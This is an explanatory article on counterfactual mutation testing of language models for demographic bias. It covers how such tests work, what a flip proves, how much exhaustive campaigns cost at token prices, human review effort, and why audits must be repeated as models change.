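# The cost of testing language models for bias by mutation, and how to reduce it across releases and large corpora

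## What does a mutation test for bias do?

Language models are programs that learn from large collections of text and then label or write text. Developers have built them to judge whether financial news is good or bad and to screen online comments for abuse, and hospitals are piloting them to help decide how urgently a patient needs care. In most of these jobs, the answer should not depend on whether the text mentions a man or a woman, or an American or a Chinese company. A mutation test for bias checks this directly. The tester changes a demographic detail in a text, such as "he" to "she", runs the model on both versions and sees whether the answer changes.

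One mutation test takes two runs of the model, but testers apply it to whole corpora, with many possible changes per text, and repeat it for every model and release. Most of those runs reveal nothing. How much of the work a tester can skip depends partly on what a single test can establish.

The original is the text from the corpus, a mutant is a changed copy of it, and the two together make a pair. If the model answers the two texts differently, the pair flips, and testers call it bias-revealing. The flip rate is the share of tested pairs that flip. Many papers call this the bias rate or error rate.

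### The idea behind the test

The test rests on a counterfactual, a question about what would have happened had one thing been different. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, put that question to models that detect toxic comments. Their baseline model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a probability of 2%. They call a classifier *f* counterfactually fair if

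|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every text x and every counterfactual x′ that the tester generates from it, where ε is the difference the tester will tolerate. This is a modest version of the idea. It swaps words in a text and leaves open what a writer would have written about a different person, which might differ in more than a pronoun.

Software engineers developed much the same procedure to solve a different problem. An ordinary software test needs an oracle, a way to know the correct output, and for many programs nobody has one. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou et al., 2026) surveys the usual solution, which is to check a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the outputs for related inputs should compare. *Meta-Fair* (Romero-Arjona, Parejo et al., 2025) gives the example of an online bookshop. Nobody can verify hundreds of results for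 "mystery" by hand, but the same books should appear whether the customer sorts them by price or by title, so a difference between the two lists reveals a fault.

For bias, the relation is f(x) = f(x′). The tester doesn't need to know whether "positive" is the right label for a sentence, only that the original and the mutant should get the same label. A program can therefore generate thousands of tests without human labels. However, a model that gives both sentences the same wrong label passes.

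A mutation test for bias looks for faults in a model by changing its inputs, while leaving the model itself unchanged. It can be confused with the older technique of mutation testing in software engineering, where engineers grade their existing tests by making small changes to a program's code and counting how many of the altered programs the tests catch.

### HInter, step by step

In *HInter*, Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025) automated the procedure with a tool of the same name that can change two demographic attributes at once. It starts with a dictionary of word pairs, which they drew from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a collection of social media posts that annotators marked for the stereotypes they imply. In *Towards a more efficient bias detection in financial language models*, Hadj Kacem, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026) ran HInter on financial news with three lists of terms,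 covering gender, race and body. The lists include pairs such as "he" and "she", "businessman" and "businesswoman", and "Black" and "White". The race list also covers nationality, with pairs such as "American" and "Chinese".

HInter searches each original for dictionary terms and replaces them. A mutation is atomic if it changes one attribute and intersectional if it changes two at once, such as gender and race. The second term comes from the idea in legal scholarship that people in two disadvantaged groups can face treatment that neither membership explains alone.

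Blind replacement produces some ungrammatical sentences. "Her" corresponds to both "his" and "him", so "She raised her forecast" can become "He raised him forecast". A model might well answer that sentence differently, but the change would not be evidence of bias. HInter therefore checks the grammar before it runs the model. A parser works out how the words in each version depend on one another (which word is the subject, which one marks possession), and HInter discards the mutant if its structure does not match the original's. Souani and colleagues found that this cut the number of invalid test inputs roughly tenfold. It also saves the model runs that the discarded mutants would have needed.

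The last step is to compare the answers. This is trivial with a classifier, since the output is one of a few labels. Hadj Kacem and colleagues also tested two generative models, which can reply with anything, so they restricted the first word to forms of "positive", "negative" and "neutral" and always took the model's most probable choice. When answers are open-ended, comparing the strings literally would flag harmless rewording as bias, so testers need a judge, often another language model. The best judge that Romero-Arjona and colleagues tried was a majority vote of three models. It scored 0.79 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect judge.

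### One sentence, three mutants

Hadj Kacem and colleagues illustrate the double change with the sentence "He leads the American firm to success." Suppose a model picks the more probable of two labels, positive and negative. The sentences below are based on their example, but the probabilities are invented.

| Change | Sentence | Probability of "positive" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | He leads the American firm to success. | 0.60 | positive |
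| Gender | She leads the American firm to success. | 0.55 | positive |
| Race | He leads the Asian firm to success. | 0.54 | positive |
| Gender and race | She leads the Asian firm to success. | 0.49 | negative |

Neither atomic mutant flips, but the intersectional one does. This is a hidden intersectional bias, a flip that appears when two attributes change together but not when either changes alone. In one of the hidden cases that Souani and colleagues list, "British" became "Pakistani" and "people" became "trans women". To show that a flip is hidden, the tester has to run all three mutants of the same original.

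"Hidden" refers to what the labels show. In the invented example, changing the gender lowers the probability by 0.05, changing the race lowers it by 0.06, and changing both lowers it by 0.11, the sum of the two. This imaginary model therefore has no special reaction to Asian women. It has two small, separate reactions that change the label only when they add up. A tester with access to the probabilities could distinguish this from a real interaction, where the joint shift is larger than the sum, but a tester who sees only the labels could not. In both cases the label changes, and a test that altered one attribute at a time would have missed it.

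How often flips are hidden varies a great deal by model. In the tests by Souani and colleagues, about 14.6% of HInter's mutants produced a flip, and 16.6% of those flips were hidden. On financial news, around 30% of intersectional flips were hidden for four of the five models that Hadj Kacem and colleagues tested, but only 4% were for the fifth, a generative model called FinMA. A tester who left out the double changes would have missed these hidden flips. They are rare as a share of all intersectional pairs. FinBERT, one of the small classifiers, flipped on 0.75% of those pairs, so roughly two pairs per thousand were hidden flips.

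### What a flip proves

A flip shows that the answer depends on the words the tester changed. It is evidence of bias only if the answer should have stayed the same and the demographic meaning of the words caused the change, rather than the mere fact that the tester edited the text.

Some dictionary entries change the meaning of a sentence in ways that could justify a different answer. The financial dictionary pairs "CEO" with "Assistant" because both jobs are stereotypically gendered. But an expectation of record profits is much more newsworthy from a chief executive than from an assistant, so a model that answers the two differently may be reading correctly. Replacing "man" with "autistic man" adds a fact that the original left open, and one of HInter's examples replaces "cute" with "manly", which has a different meaning. The grammar check doesn't catch swaps like "CEO" and "Assistant",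 because replacing one noun with another leaves the sentence well formed. Hadj Kacem and colleagues count every change of label as a biased prediction, so some of the flips in their rates may be sensible responses to a changed meaning. Flips caused by swapping "he" and "she" in a sentence about quarterly earnings deserve far more weight than flips caused by swapping job titles, and audits would be more useful if they reported the two separately.

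Even a clean swap of one group for another can justify a different answer. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. In their example, "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", people use only the first as an insult. Requiring equal scores there could hurt the group the test is supposed to protect, so they concentrated on comments that human raters had judged non-toxic, where most identity swaps should not change the verdict. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, collected 16,000 questions to test whether models distinguish between groups when they should. One of their examples is the compulsory military draft in the United States, which applies to men and not to women. A model that never changes its answer when the group is swapped would get a perfect score on a mutation test but answer the draft question wrongly. This failure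 may be common. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) attributes poor results on such questions to a tendency to apply the easy rule of treating everyone alike instead of working out whether the difference matters.

Testers can deal with part of this in advance by leaving out originals for which the relation does not hold. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested five models on emergency-room cases by swapping the patient's gender and first name. They dropped 22 of their 9,368 cases from the comparison because the complaint concerned pregnancy, the prostate or something else tied to sex. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) instead keeps the cases where demographic information is relevant and scores them separately from the rest.

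The other condition, that the demographic meaning caused the flip, is harder to meet than it looks. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased a sentence instead and kept the gender the same, the model changed its answer in 14.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Any edit that changes a text's meaning also changes its wording, and this model was about as sensitive to harmless rewording as to gender. When Yang and colleagues applied the same control to an earlier study that reported sensitivity to patients' gender and to writing style, only 5 of 120 statistical tests still showed an effect.

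That is a serious objection to reading a raw flip rate as a bias rate, but the method can still detect bias. With the same control, Yang and colleagues found clear gender bias in a task where models guess people's occupations from short biographies. The control does show that a flip in 14.9% of pairs doesn't mean the model is biased in 14.9% of cases. It also adds to the cost of testing, because the model has to process every paraphrase.

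Likewise, the lack of a flip is only weak evidence that the model is unbiased. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85 when the mutation changes the patient to a woman, the answer is still "yes" and the test records no flip.

### Flips in pairs and gaps between groups

HInter tests whether mutating an individual text changes the model's answer. Much of the research on fairness instead compares groups, for example by how often a model gives men and women a favourable answer, or how often it is right about each. Young and Matthews cite a well-known example in which commercial software for guessing gender from photographs of faces erred on under 1% of lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

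The relation between the two kinds of measure is easy to see when the answer is yes or no. Take N pairs, each with a male and a female version. Let *m* be the number of pairs in which only the male version gets a yes, and *w* the number in which only the female version does. Then

flip rate = (m + w) / N

gap between the groups = (m − w) / N

The flip rate measures how often the model treats individuals arbitrarily, and the gap measures whether this puts one group at a disadvantage overall. In a test with 1,000 pairs, if 50 flips favour men and 50 favour women, the flip rate is 10% and the gap is zero. If there are 20 flips and all of them favour men, the flip rate is 2% and the gap is two percentage points.

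Young and Matthews report both. Their models assigned each patient one of five levels of urgency. The ratio in the table is the number of flips that made the woman's case less urgent divided by the number that made the man's less urgent. The gap is the difference between the share of women and the share of men who got one of the two most urgent levels.

| Model | Flip rate | Ratio of flips against women to flips against men | Group gap |
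|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 0.007 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 0.002 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 0.024 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.021 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.004 |

Before running the models, Young and Matthews decided to treat a flip rate above 5% as more than chance and a gap of up to 0.05 as acceptable. All five models exceeded the flip threshold but stayed within the gap limit. Nemotron had by far the highest flip rate, but its flips went almost equally in both directions, and it flipped even more often (63.5%) when Young and Matthews removed name, age and gender from both halves of each pair. Much of its flip rate is therefore probably instability. DeepSeek flipped about as often as Mistral, but roughly two thirds of its flips went against women. That result is more worrying for a hospital, and it can't be seen from the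 flip rate alone.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (Pan, Daly and colleagues, 2026) compared three models on three decision tasks, with and without written reasoning before the answer. Reasoning raised the flip rate in all nine combinations of model and task, but the group gap grew in four, shrank in four and stayed about the same in one. When QwQ-32B predicted people's incomes, for instance, reasoning raised the flip rate between the sexes from 3.2% to 9.0% while the group gap shrank by 0.018, so an auditor who measured only the group gap would have concluded that reasoning made the model fairer.

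A model can have no flips and still be much more accurate for one group than another. Garg and colleagues explain that this can happen when texts about two groups deal with different subjects. The model may treat both versions of every swapped pair identically, yet be right only about the subjects that come up with one of the groups. No number of extra mutants would expose this gap, because finding it requires correct answers to compare with, and a mutation test doesn't use them. Measuring the direction of bias requires no further model runs, since the tester already has both answers for every pair and only has to record which version received the less favourable one. However, *Instability Floors* (2026) shows by simulation that effects favouring men in some cases and women in others can cancel out in a net count.

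## What does one exhaustive campaign cost?

A campaign is one complete round of bias testing on one version of a model, and an exhaustive campaign runs every valid mutant of every original in the corpus. At current prices, an exhaustive campaign can cost from about three dollars to several million. A tester needs to know roughly where a campaign falls in that range before cutting coverage to save money.

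### The cost formula

The first thing to work out is how many times the model has to run:

calls = N × (1 + m) × W × R

N is the number of originals, and m is the average number of valid mutants per original. W is the number of prompt wordings the tester tries, and R is the number of times the model answers each text under each wording. The 1 stands for the original, which doesn't need to run again for each mutant because the tester can compare the same answer with all of them.

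Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, and they set separate prices for the tokens a model reads and those it writes. So

cost of calls = calls × (tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price)

The tester then adds the cost of judging, if the answers are open-ended, and of the people who inspect the flips.

The factor m grows fastest because the numbers of replacements for different attributes multiply in intersectional mutants. Suppose the dictionary offers one replacement for "He" and five for "American" in the sentence "He leads the American firm to success". That gives one gender mutant, five race mutants and 1 × 5 = 5 that change both, or 11 in total. If the sentence also contained a body-related term with three replacements, there would be 9 atomic mutants and 5 + 3 + 15 = 23 intersectional ones. The total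 would nearly triple to 32, and changing all three attributes at once would add another 15. Souani and colleagues stopped at two simultaneous changes because of the computation required.

W is 1 for a classifier that takes only a text, without instructions. For a model that needs a prompt, a flip might occur under one wording of the question but not under another, so a careful tester tries several wordings.

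R can also be 1 if the model always gives the same answer to the same text. But many models pick their words partly at random, which alone produces flips. Suppose a model has no bias and answers "positive" with probability 0.9 and "negative" with probability 0.1 to both halves of a pair. If the tester runs each half once, the answers differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. The tester can measure this background rate with only one more run of each original, which shows how often the answer changes when the text doesn't.

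Deciding whether one particular pair reveals bias takes many more runs. Small tests can also need many repeats. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) ran 11 models up to 80 times on each question of several mathematics competitions. On two of these, each with only a few dozen questions, the ranking of the models settled only after an average of about 27 and 44 runs. A flip rate averaged over thousands of pairs should need far fewer repeats.

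### Making and checking the mutants

The formula counts only valid mutants, but finding them also requires generating and checking many invalid ones. Souani and colleagues ran HInter on 213,800 texts: film reviews, contract clauses, European Union laws, and documents from the US Supreme Court and the European Court of Human Rights. HInter generated about 132 million mutants, and its grammar check discarded 97.58% of them, leaving about 3.2 million. That is roughly 600 generated mutants and 15 valid ones per text, although some texts may count twice because Souani and colleagues generated inputs at two length limits.

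To test how useful the check was, the study also ran the discarded mutants through 16 small classifiers trained on the legal texts. It left out its two large models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, because running millions of discarded inputs on them would have cost too much. The classifiers produced 8,383,471 flips in all, and 7,604,247 (91%) came from discarded mutants. Double changes caused 6.9 million of the flips from discarded mutants, and single changes caused 0.7 million.

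Souani and colleagues call the 7.6 million flips false positives based on the parser's output, since there were too many to read. They also ran a sample through Grammarly, a commercial writing checker. The discarded mutants scored 73.4 on average and their originals 78.4. The gap is small, but one broken phrase in a long legal text would barely lower the score, so it is unclear how many of the discarded mutants were unusable.

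The check was also the slowest part of the experiments. Souani and colleagues took 3 days to generate the inputs when they limited texts to 512 tokens, and 21 days when they allowed 4,096. Testing the 16 classifiers then took about 4 days, and testing GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 took about 14 days.

The paper also reports total computing time, but the totals don't match the hardware it describes. It gives 16,000 and 110,000 CPU-days for generating the inputs, and 2,700 and 2,800 GPU-days for running the models. (A GPU is the kind of chip that runs most language models.) The paper describes a single server with two processors and four GPUs, which could supply only 16 GPU-days in 4 days and 56 in 14 days. The reported totals would have needed 675 and 200 GPUs. Even if "days" is a slip for "hours", 2,700 GPU-hours in 4 days takes 28 GPUs. Perhaps the tests ran on a cluster of many such servers, but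 without knowing how many, we can't calculate a cost per test from these figures.

The check is fast enough to be practical on short texts. Hadj Kacem and colleagues generated all their mutants of financial sentences in a few hours on an ordinary workstation without a GPU.

Whether to parse the mutants before or after running the model depends on which step takes less compute. At HInter's discard rate, parsing first avoids about 40 of every 41 model runs, so it is clearly the better order when the model needs a lot of compute. A small classifier may need less compute per text than the parser, in which case it is better to run the model on everything and parse only the mutants that flip its prediction. The tester then doesn't know how many pairs were valid, and can't calculate a flip rate without parsing a sample of the rest.

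### A priced example with short texts

The corpus of Hadj Kacem and colleagues, for example, has 16,969 originals and 125,161 mutants, so m is about 7.4. A campaign with one wording and one run takes 142,130 calls if each original runs once, or 250,322 if the tester needlessly reruns the original for every pair.

The sentences are 42 to 186 words long. A sentence in the middle of that range is about 150 tokens by the rule of thumb in Anthropic's *Pricing*, and the instruction to classify its sentiment adds about 35. The calculation below therefore assumes 200 input tokens per call and 5 output tokens for a one-word answer.

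The cheap model in this estimate is GPT-6 Luna, for which OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. The expensive one is Claude Fable 5.2, which costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The model that reasons before it answers is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists at the same prices as Claude Fable 5.2.

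Reasoning costs more because the model writes more tokens, and OpenAI charges for them at the output rate. Its rates are the same at every level of reasoning. The table assumes that a model writes 1,000 tokens before classifying a sentence, but the actual number varies. The last column multiplies the bill by 25, for a tester who tries five wordings and runs each five times.

| Model and type of answer | One wording, one run | Five wordings, five runs |
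|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, one word | $3.20 | $80 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, one word | $256 | $6,400 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 1,000 tokens of reasoning, then one word | $5,900 | $149,000 |

Exhaustive testing is affordable for short texts, one-word answers and one cheap model, so a tester has little reason to run only some of the tests. Even on the expensive model, a single pass costs less than a day of an engineer's time. Hadj Kacem and colleagues describe exhaustive testing as computationally expensive, but at these prices one campaign on their own corpus costs very little. Their case for cutting the cost is stronger when a developer repeats the campaign for many models and releases.

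Reasoning can make even cheap models much more expensive to test. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning per call, Luna's bill rises from $3.20 to about $74. On Astra, every further 1,000 tokens per call adds about $5,700. Turning reasoning off may not be possible, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page for the previous version, lists "low" as the least reasoning a user can select. A test without reasoning could also miss flips that users of the reasoning model would encounter, because reasoning raised the flip rate in all nine comparisons by Pan and colleagues.

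Anthropic halves its prices for customers who submit requests in bulk and can wait for the answers, and OpenAI does the same for GPT-6 Astra. A bias campaign is rarely urgent, so most testers could pay half the amounts in the table.

### Millions of long documents

Suppose a legal publisher audits a model on 2 million documents of 4,000 tokens each, close to the upper limit in the HInter experiments. With the same 7.4 mutants per original, the campaign takes 16.8 million calls and 67 billion input tokens. Running one wording once would cost about $6,700 on GPT-6 Luna, $540,000 on Claude Fable 5.2 and $1.2 million on GPT-6.2 Astra with 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Running five wordings five times each would cost about $170,000, $13 million and $30 million, respectively.

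Even these figures are probably too low, because they use a value of m taken from single sentences, and a longer text contains more words that the dictionary can replace. If a document is twice as long and contains twice as many replaceable terms for each attribute, it has four times as many intersectional mutants, each twice as long, so the number of tokens would rise eightfold. In practice the growth should be slower, because long documents repeat the same terms. A judgment that contains "she" two hundred times still has only one term to replace, since a mutation changes every occurrence together.

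Developers also offer a discount for repeated text. If many requests begin with the same words, the developer can store its processing of that beginning and charge less to reuse it. On Claude Fable 5.2, the price of reused input falls from $8 to $0.20 per million tokens. Two mutants of a judgment are nearly identical, but the discount applies only up to the first word that differs. The sample texts that Souani and colleagues took from the European Court of Human Rights begin with the applicant's year of birth and place of residence, so a pronoun or nationality is likely to appear early, and most of the document would come after it and be charged at full price. The discount works better for instructions and worked examples that stay the same in every call, such as the list of 100 possible labels that the prompt for the set of EU laws has to include.

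### Judges and agents

Open-ended answers need a judge, unlike one-word answers. The three-model vote that did best in the tests by Romero-Arjona and colleagues would need 375,483 calls to judge the 125,161 financial pairs, more than two and a half times as many calls as the model under test receives.

Judging can cost more than generating the answers if the judges are expensive. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 writes 300-token answers for the financial corpus, at a cost of about $1,900, and each judge reads 800 tokens (both answers and some instructions) before giving a one-word verdict. Three judges at the price of GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's mid-priced model at $2 and $10, would add about $620. Three judges as expensive as Fable would add about $2,500, more than the answers cost.

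Published evaluations show the same sensitivity. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) compiles the costs of several tests, including PaperBench, which asks AI agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. Running one agent cost about $8,000 in model fees. Grading the results with a small model added $1,320, but a larger model would have cost about $16,600, roughly twice the cost of running the agent.

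Agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, such as searching the web or running code, cost far more to test than classifiers. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs agents through shared tests, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or $1.84 per run. At that average, a campaign of 142,130 runs, the size of the financial example, would cost about $260,000.

Costs vary widely around the average. Running a single agent once through GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, cost between $7.80 and $2,829. A bias test that ran every GAIA task plus an average of 7.4 mutants of each would raise the upper figure to almost $24,000. Costs vary partly because of the software that wraps around the model and controls its steps. In one comparison, the cost of identical tasks differed 33-fold between setups. A tester therefore can't estimate the bill from the model's token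 prices alone and should run a few tasks first.

Agents' results also vary between runs, so a single run is weak evidence. On one customer-service test, an agent succeeded in 60% of single runs but completed only 25% of tasks in all eight runs. Hugging Face estimates that running everything eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. In a bias test, an agent this inconsistent would produce many flips unrelated to demographics, so repeated runs would be hard to avoid.

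A tester could save money by stopping agents early, but this may change what the test measures. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt on their main tests, with five attempts at each task. These budgets were ten to a thousand times the usual ones, and on several tests the models kept improving well past the usual limits. Newer models generally achieved more with large budgets. They measured capability rather than bias, but stopping early is also a problem for bias tests, because an agent that runs out of tokens halfway through a loan application never reaches the decision the auditor wants to compare.

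At GPT-6.2 Astra's list prices, a 5-million-token attempt would cost $2 if every token were reused input and $200 if every token were output. Real attempts cost something in between, and each pair needs at least two attempts. The budgets also exclude the tokens that judges used.

### Will falling prices solve the problem?

Token prices have fallen so fast that waiting could make a campaign cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the decline at very roughly five- to tenfold a year for a given level of capability. In one of its examples, a model needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of a hard mathematics benchmark in April 2025. By December, a newer model needed about 5 million, and the result cost about a third as much even though each token was more expensive. Estimates differ widely with the task and the method. *The Price of Progress*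 (2025) cites yearly declines of about 3-fold and 24-fold on two mathematics tests, and of 10- to 1,000-fold for token prices at a fixed level of performance.

An audit has to test the model that people are using, so it may not benefit from the fastest price falls. Estimates of a tenfold fall each year, which would cut the cost of the $540,000 legal campaign to $5,400 in two years, track the cheapest model that can reach a fixed standard. Prices at the top of the range have fallen much more slowly. Claude Opus 4 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens when Anthropic released it in May 2025, and Fable 5.2, at $8 and $40, costs a little over half as much. Old models don't necessarily become cheaper either. Anthropic's price list still showed Opus 4 at its original rates after several generations of successors. An organisation that keeps such a model in service pays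 the old price for every test, and if it switches to a cheaper model, it has to audit the new one.

The number of tokens per answer is also rising. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that much of the recent progress in AI comes from training models to make use of longer outputs, which users must pay for with every answer. In response, Epoch AI accepts much of this but expects the extra cost to be temporary, because the cost of any given capability soon drops. It adds that small models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their ability. Brittleness matters for mutation testing because a model whose answers change easily with small changes in wording needs more control runs with paraphrases.

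In the priced example, 1,000 tokens of reasoning made Luna's bill 23 times larger, and five wordings with five runs each made it 25 times larger. Either increase would offset more than a year of price declines at Epoch AI's fastest rate. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected published evaluation results for thousands of models and estimated that rerunning the evaluations would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. That estimate excludes agents, reasoning models, repeated runs and human labelling, which the paper says would raise it by further orders of magnitude.

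Falling prices will probably make exhaustive testing routine for classifiers that read long documents, where the number of tokens per call is fairly stable. They are much less likely to do so soon for agents and models that reason at length, which are also the systems organisations are most likely to trust with complicated decisions about people.

### The people who read the flips

The remaining cost is human review, which falling token prices don't reduce. When a mutation flips the model's output, someone has to look at the pair to check whether the model was responding sensibly to a changed meaning, as when "CEO" becomes "Assistant".

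The models that Hadj Kacem and colleagues tested flipped on about 0.6% to 6% of pairs, or 750 to 7,500 flips in 125,161 pairs. If a person takes two minutes to read both versions and decide whether the change of label is justified, reviewing all the flips takes 25 to 250 hours. At $30 an hour, that costs $750 to $7,500, while running the cheap model costs $3.20, so human review accounts for nearly all the expense in the case where exhaustive testing looks most affordable.

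Long documents can produce too many flips for people to read them all. HInter's intersectional flip rates on the four legal datasets ranged from about 5% to 22%. At 5%, the 2 million documents would yield about 740,000 flips. If each took ten minutes to read, one person would need about 60 years of full-time work. At $100 an hour, this would cost $12 million, far more than a single pass on any of the three models. An organisation with this many flips will read only a small part of them. It can still use the rest to calculate a rate or retrain the model, but they will include any mistakes that the dictionary and the grammar check let through.

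Testers can reduce the reading by grouping the flips. Flips are concentrated in some of the documents. In the HInter experiments, about 40% of originals produced at least one intersectional flip, and a reader who takes all the flips from one document together has to read it only once. Sorting by word pair is quicker still, because the reader can judge a pair such as "CEO" and "Assistant" once for hundreds of flips. It is even better to review the word pairs before the campaign starts. HInter's dictionary has 444 words across its three lists, and Souani and colleagues checked the pairs by hand. A second reviewer with a particular corpus in mind could go through it in an afternoon, and removing each doubtful pair would save both model runs and reading.

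## Why must the audit be repeated?

The prices so far are for one campaign, on one version of one model. Most organisations will need many. They use several models, developers replace those models every few months, and a developer can change how a model behaves without changing its name. Roughly,

yearly cost = cost of one campaign × number of models × tests per model per year

A company that uses five equally expensive models and tests each one monthly, to catch new releases and unannounced changes, would run 60 campaigns a year.

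| Corpus and model | One campaign | 60 campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Financial sentences, GPT-6 Luna | $3.20 | $192 |
| Financial sentences, Claude Fable 5.2 | $256 | $15,400 |
| Legal documents, GPT-6 Luna | $6,700 | $402,000 |
| Legal documents, Claude Fable 5.2 | $540,000 | $32 million |

Repeating the audit also multiplies the hours of human review. At 25 to 250 hours per campaign, reviewing even the financial sentences would take 1,500 to 15,000 hours a year, minus any time reviewers save by recognising flips from the month before.

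Developers who test during training face a larger multiplier, because they save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as it learns. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models in its Pythia family, 2,464 in total, so that others could study how training changes a model. Running the financial campaign on all of them would take 350 million calls. At GPT-6 Luna's price, this would cost about $7,900, and the legal campaign would cost $16.5 million. Developers don't need to test every checkpoint for bias, but they do need to test several if they want to learn when a bias appeared while there is still time to change the training data.

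Tests run by outsiders add to the total cost. Hugging Face describes a developer, a university, an auditing firm and a journalist each paying to run much the same tests on the same models, because few testers publish the models' individual answers for others to reuse.

All this repetition is worthwhile only if a model's bias changes enough between tests to make the old result misleading.

### The same model name a year later

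Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested this directly. The prompt casts the model as a venture capitalist and gives it a short pitch for a language-learning app, with the founder's name, pronouns and university. The model decides whether to invest and how many euros. The pitch stays the same while the founder changes:

2 genders × 6 origins × 3 names × 2 levels of university × 3 countries = 216 profiles

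The origins are White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma. The elite universities are Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, and the others are Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology. Facchini ran each profile 25 times, so testing one model once took 5,400 calls.

Facchini ran three waves over 13 months: four models in September 2025, six in September 2026, and six in October 2026 on six different pitches. The waves took 248,400 calls in all. The design is in effect a small mutation test, with one original and 215 mutants, repeated many times, except that Facchini compared average investments instead of counting flips. The prompt is about 200 tokens, so a 5,400-call test would cost about $11 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices without reasoning.

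Only one of the four original models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name a year later. The table gives Facchini's results for it as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average investments divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. A positive number means the first group received more.

| Comparison | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
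|---|---|---|---|
| Elite vs other university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Women vs men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French vs White American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma vs White American name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Kurdish vs White American name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Han Chinese vs White American name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Latinx vs White American name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Chinese vs US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
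| British vs US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

An audit in 2025 would have found that GPT-4.1 favoured names of all five other origins over White American names. A year later, only the advantage for Roma names was clear. The prompts were identical both times, so the change came from OpenAI.

Taken together, the nine comparisons changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). The evidence for a change in any single comparison is much weaker. Each origin has only six names, and a model may react to a particular name rather than to the group. When Facchini treated the 36 names as the sample and corrected for making nine comparisons, no single change was statistically significant. The disappearance of the French advantage looks certain if each of the 5,400 calls is instead counted as a separate observation.

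The October wave helps separate real change from ordinary variation. For elite universities, British universities, French names and Han Chinese names, the change over the year was at least four times the change over the next five weeks. For women, Latinx names and Kurdish names, the two changes were similar in size, so the change over the year may only be the model's variation from run to run.

Facchini can't say what OpenAI changed. It might have altered the servers, the safety filters or the default settings, or replaced the model itself. In 2025 the software also didn't record which model answered each call, so the model used in the first wave has to be inferred from the code that Facchini ran.

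### Which of these biases matter?

Facchini chose to track the premium for elite graduates because it is large and appears in every model, but doesn't call it unfair. Education is not a protected attribute in the way that gender and ethnicity are, and a preference for elite graduates might be economically justified. The premium was positive in all 16 tests that used the original pitch. Across the six pitches in October, which ranged from delivery software to second-hand children's clothes, it held in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

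The gender results are almost as consistent. Women received more than men in all 16 tests with the original pitch, with *d* between 0.07 and 0.54, and clearly more in 35 of the 36 combinations in October. The origin results are the least reliable. Facchini did not check whether people associate the names with the intended groups, and in 13 of the 16 tests, dropping a single name reversed one of the smaller origin effects.

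The elite premium also varied with the pitch, and within each model except GPT-5.6 Sol it was 1.6 to 2.7 times as large for one pitch as for another. By comparison, GPT-4.1's premium was only 1.3 times as large in 2025 as in 2026. An audit that uses a single text may therefore be less accurate on the day it is run than an audit that uses several texts would be a year later.

### What happens when a successor takes over

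The other three original models were no longer available on the services Facchini had used to test them, so Facchini tested their successors. The elite gap in the next table is the average investment in founders from elite universities minus the average investment in other founders, counting a refusal as zero. The figures for GPT-4.1 come from September 2026, when Facchini tested it on the same day as its successor.

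| Original and successor | Elite gap, original | Elite gap, successor | Advantage for women (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 → V4 Pro | €31,421 | €75,055 | 0.19 → 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → 3.7 Flash | €32,141 | €21,051 | 0.22 → 0.25 |
| Mistral Large 2411 → 2512 | €24,084 | €19,691 | 0.07 → 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5.6 Sol | €12,966 | €24,987 | 0.22 → 0.15 |

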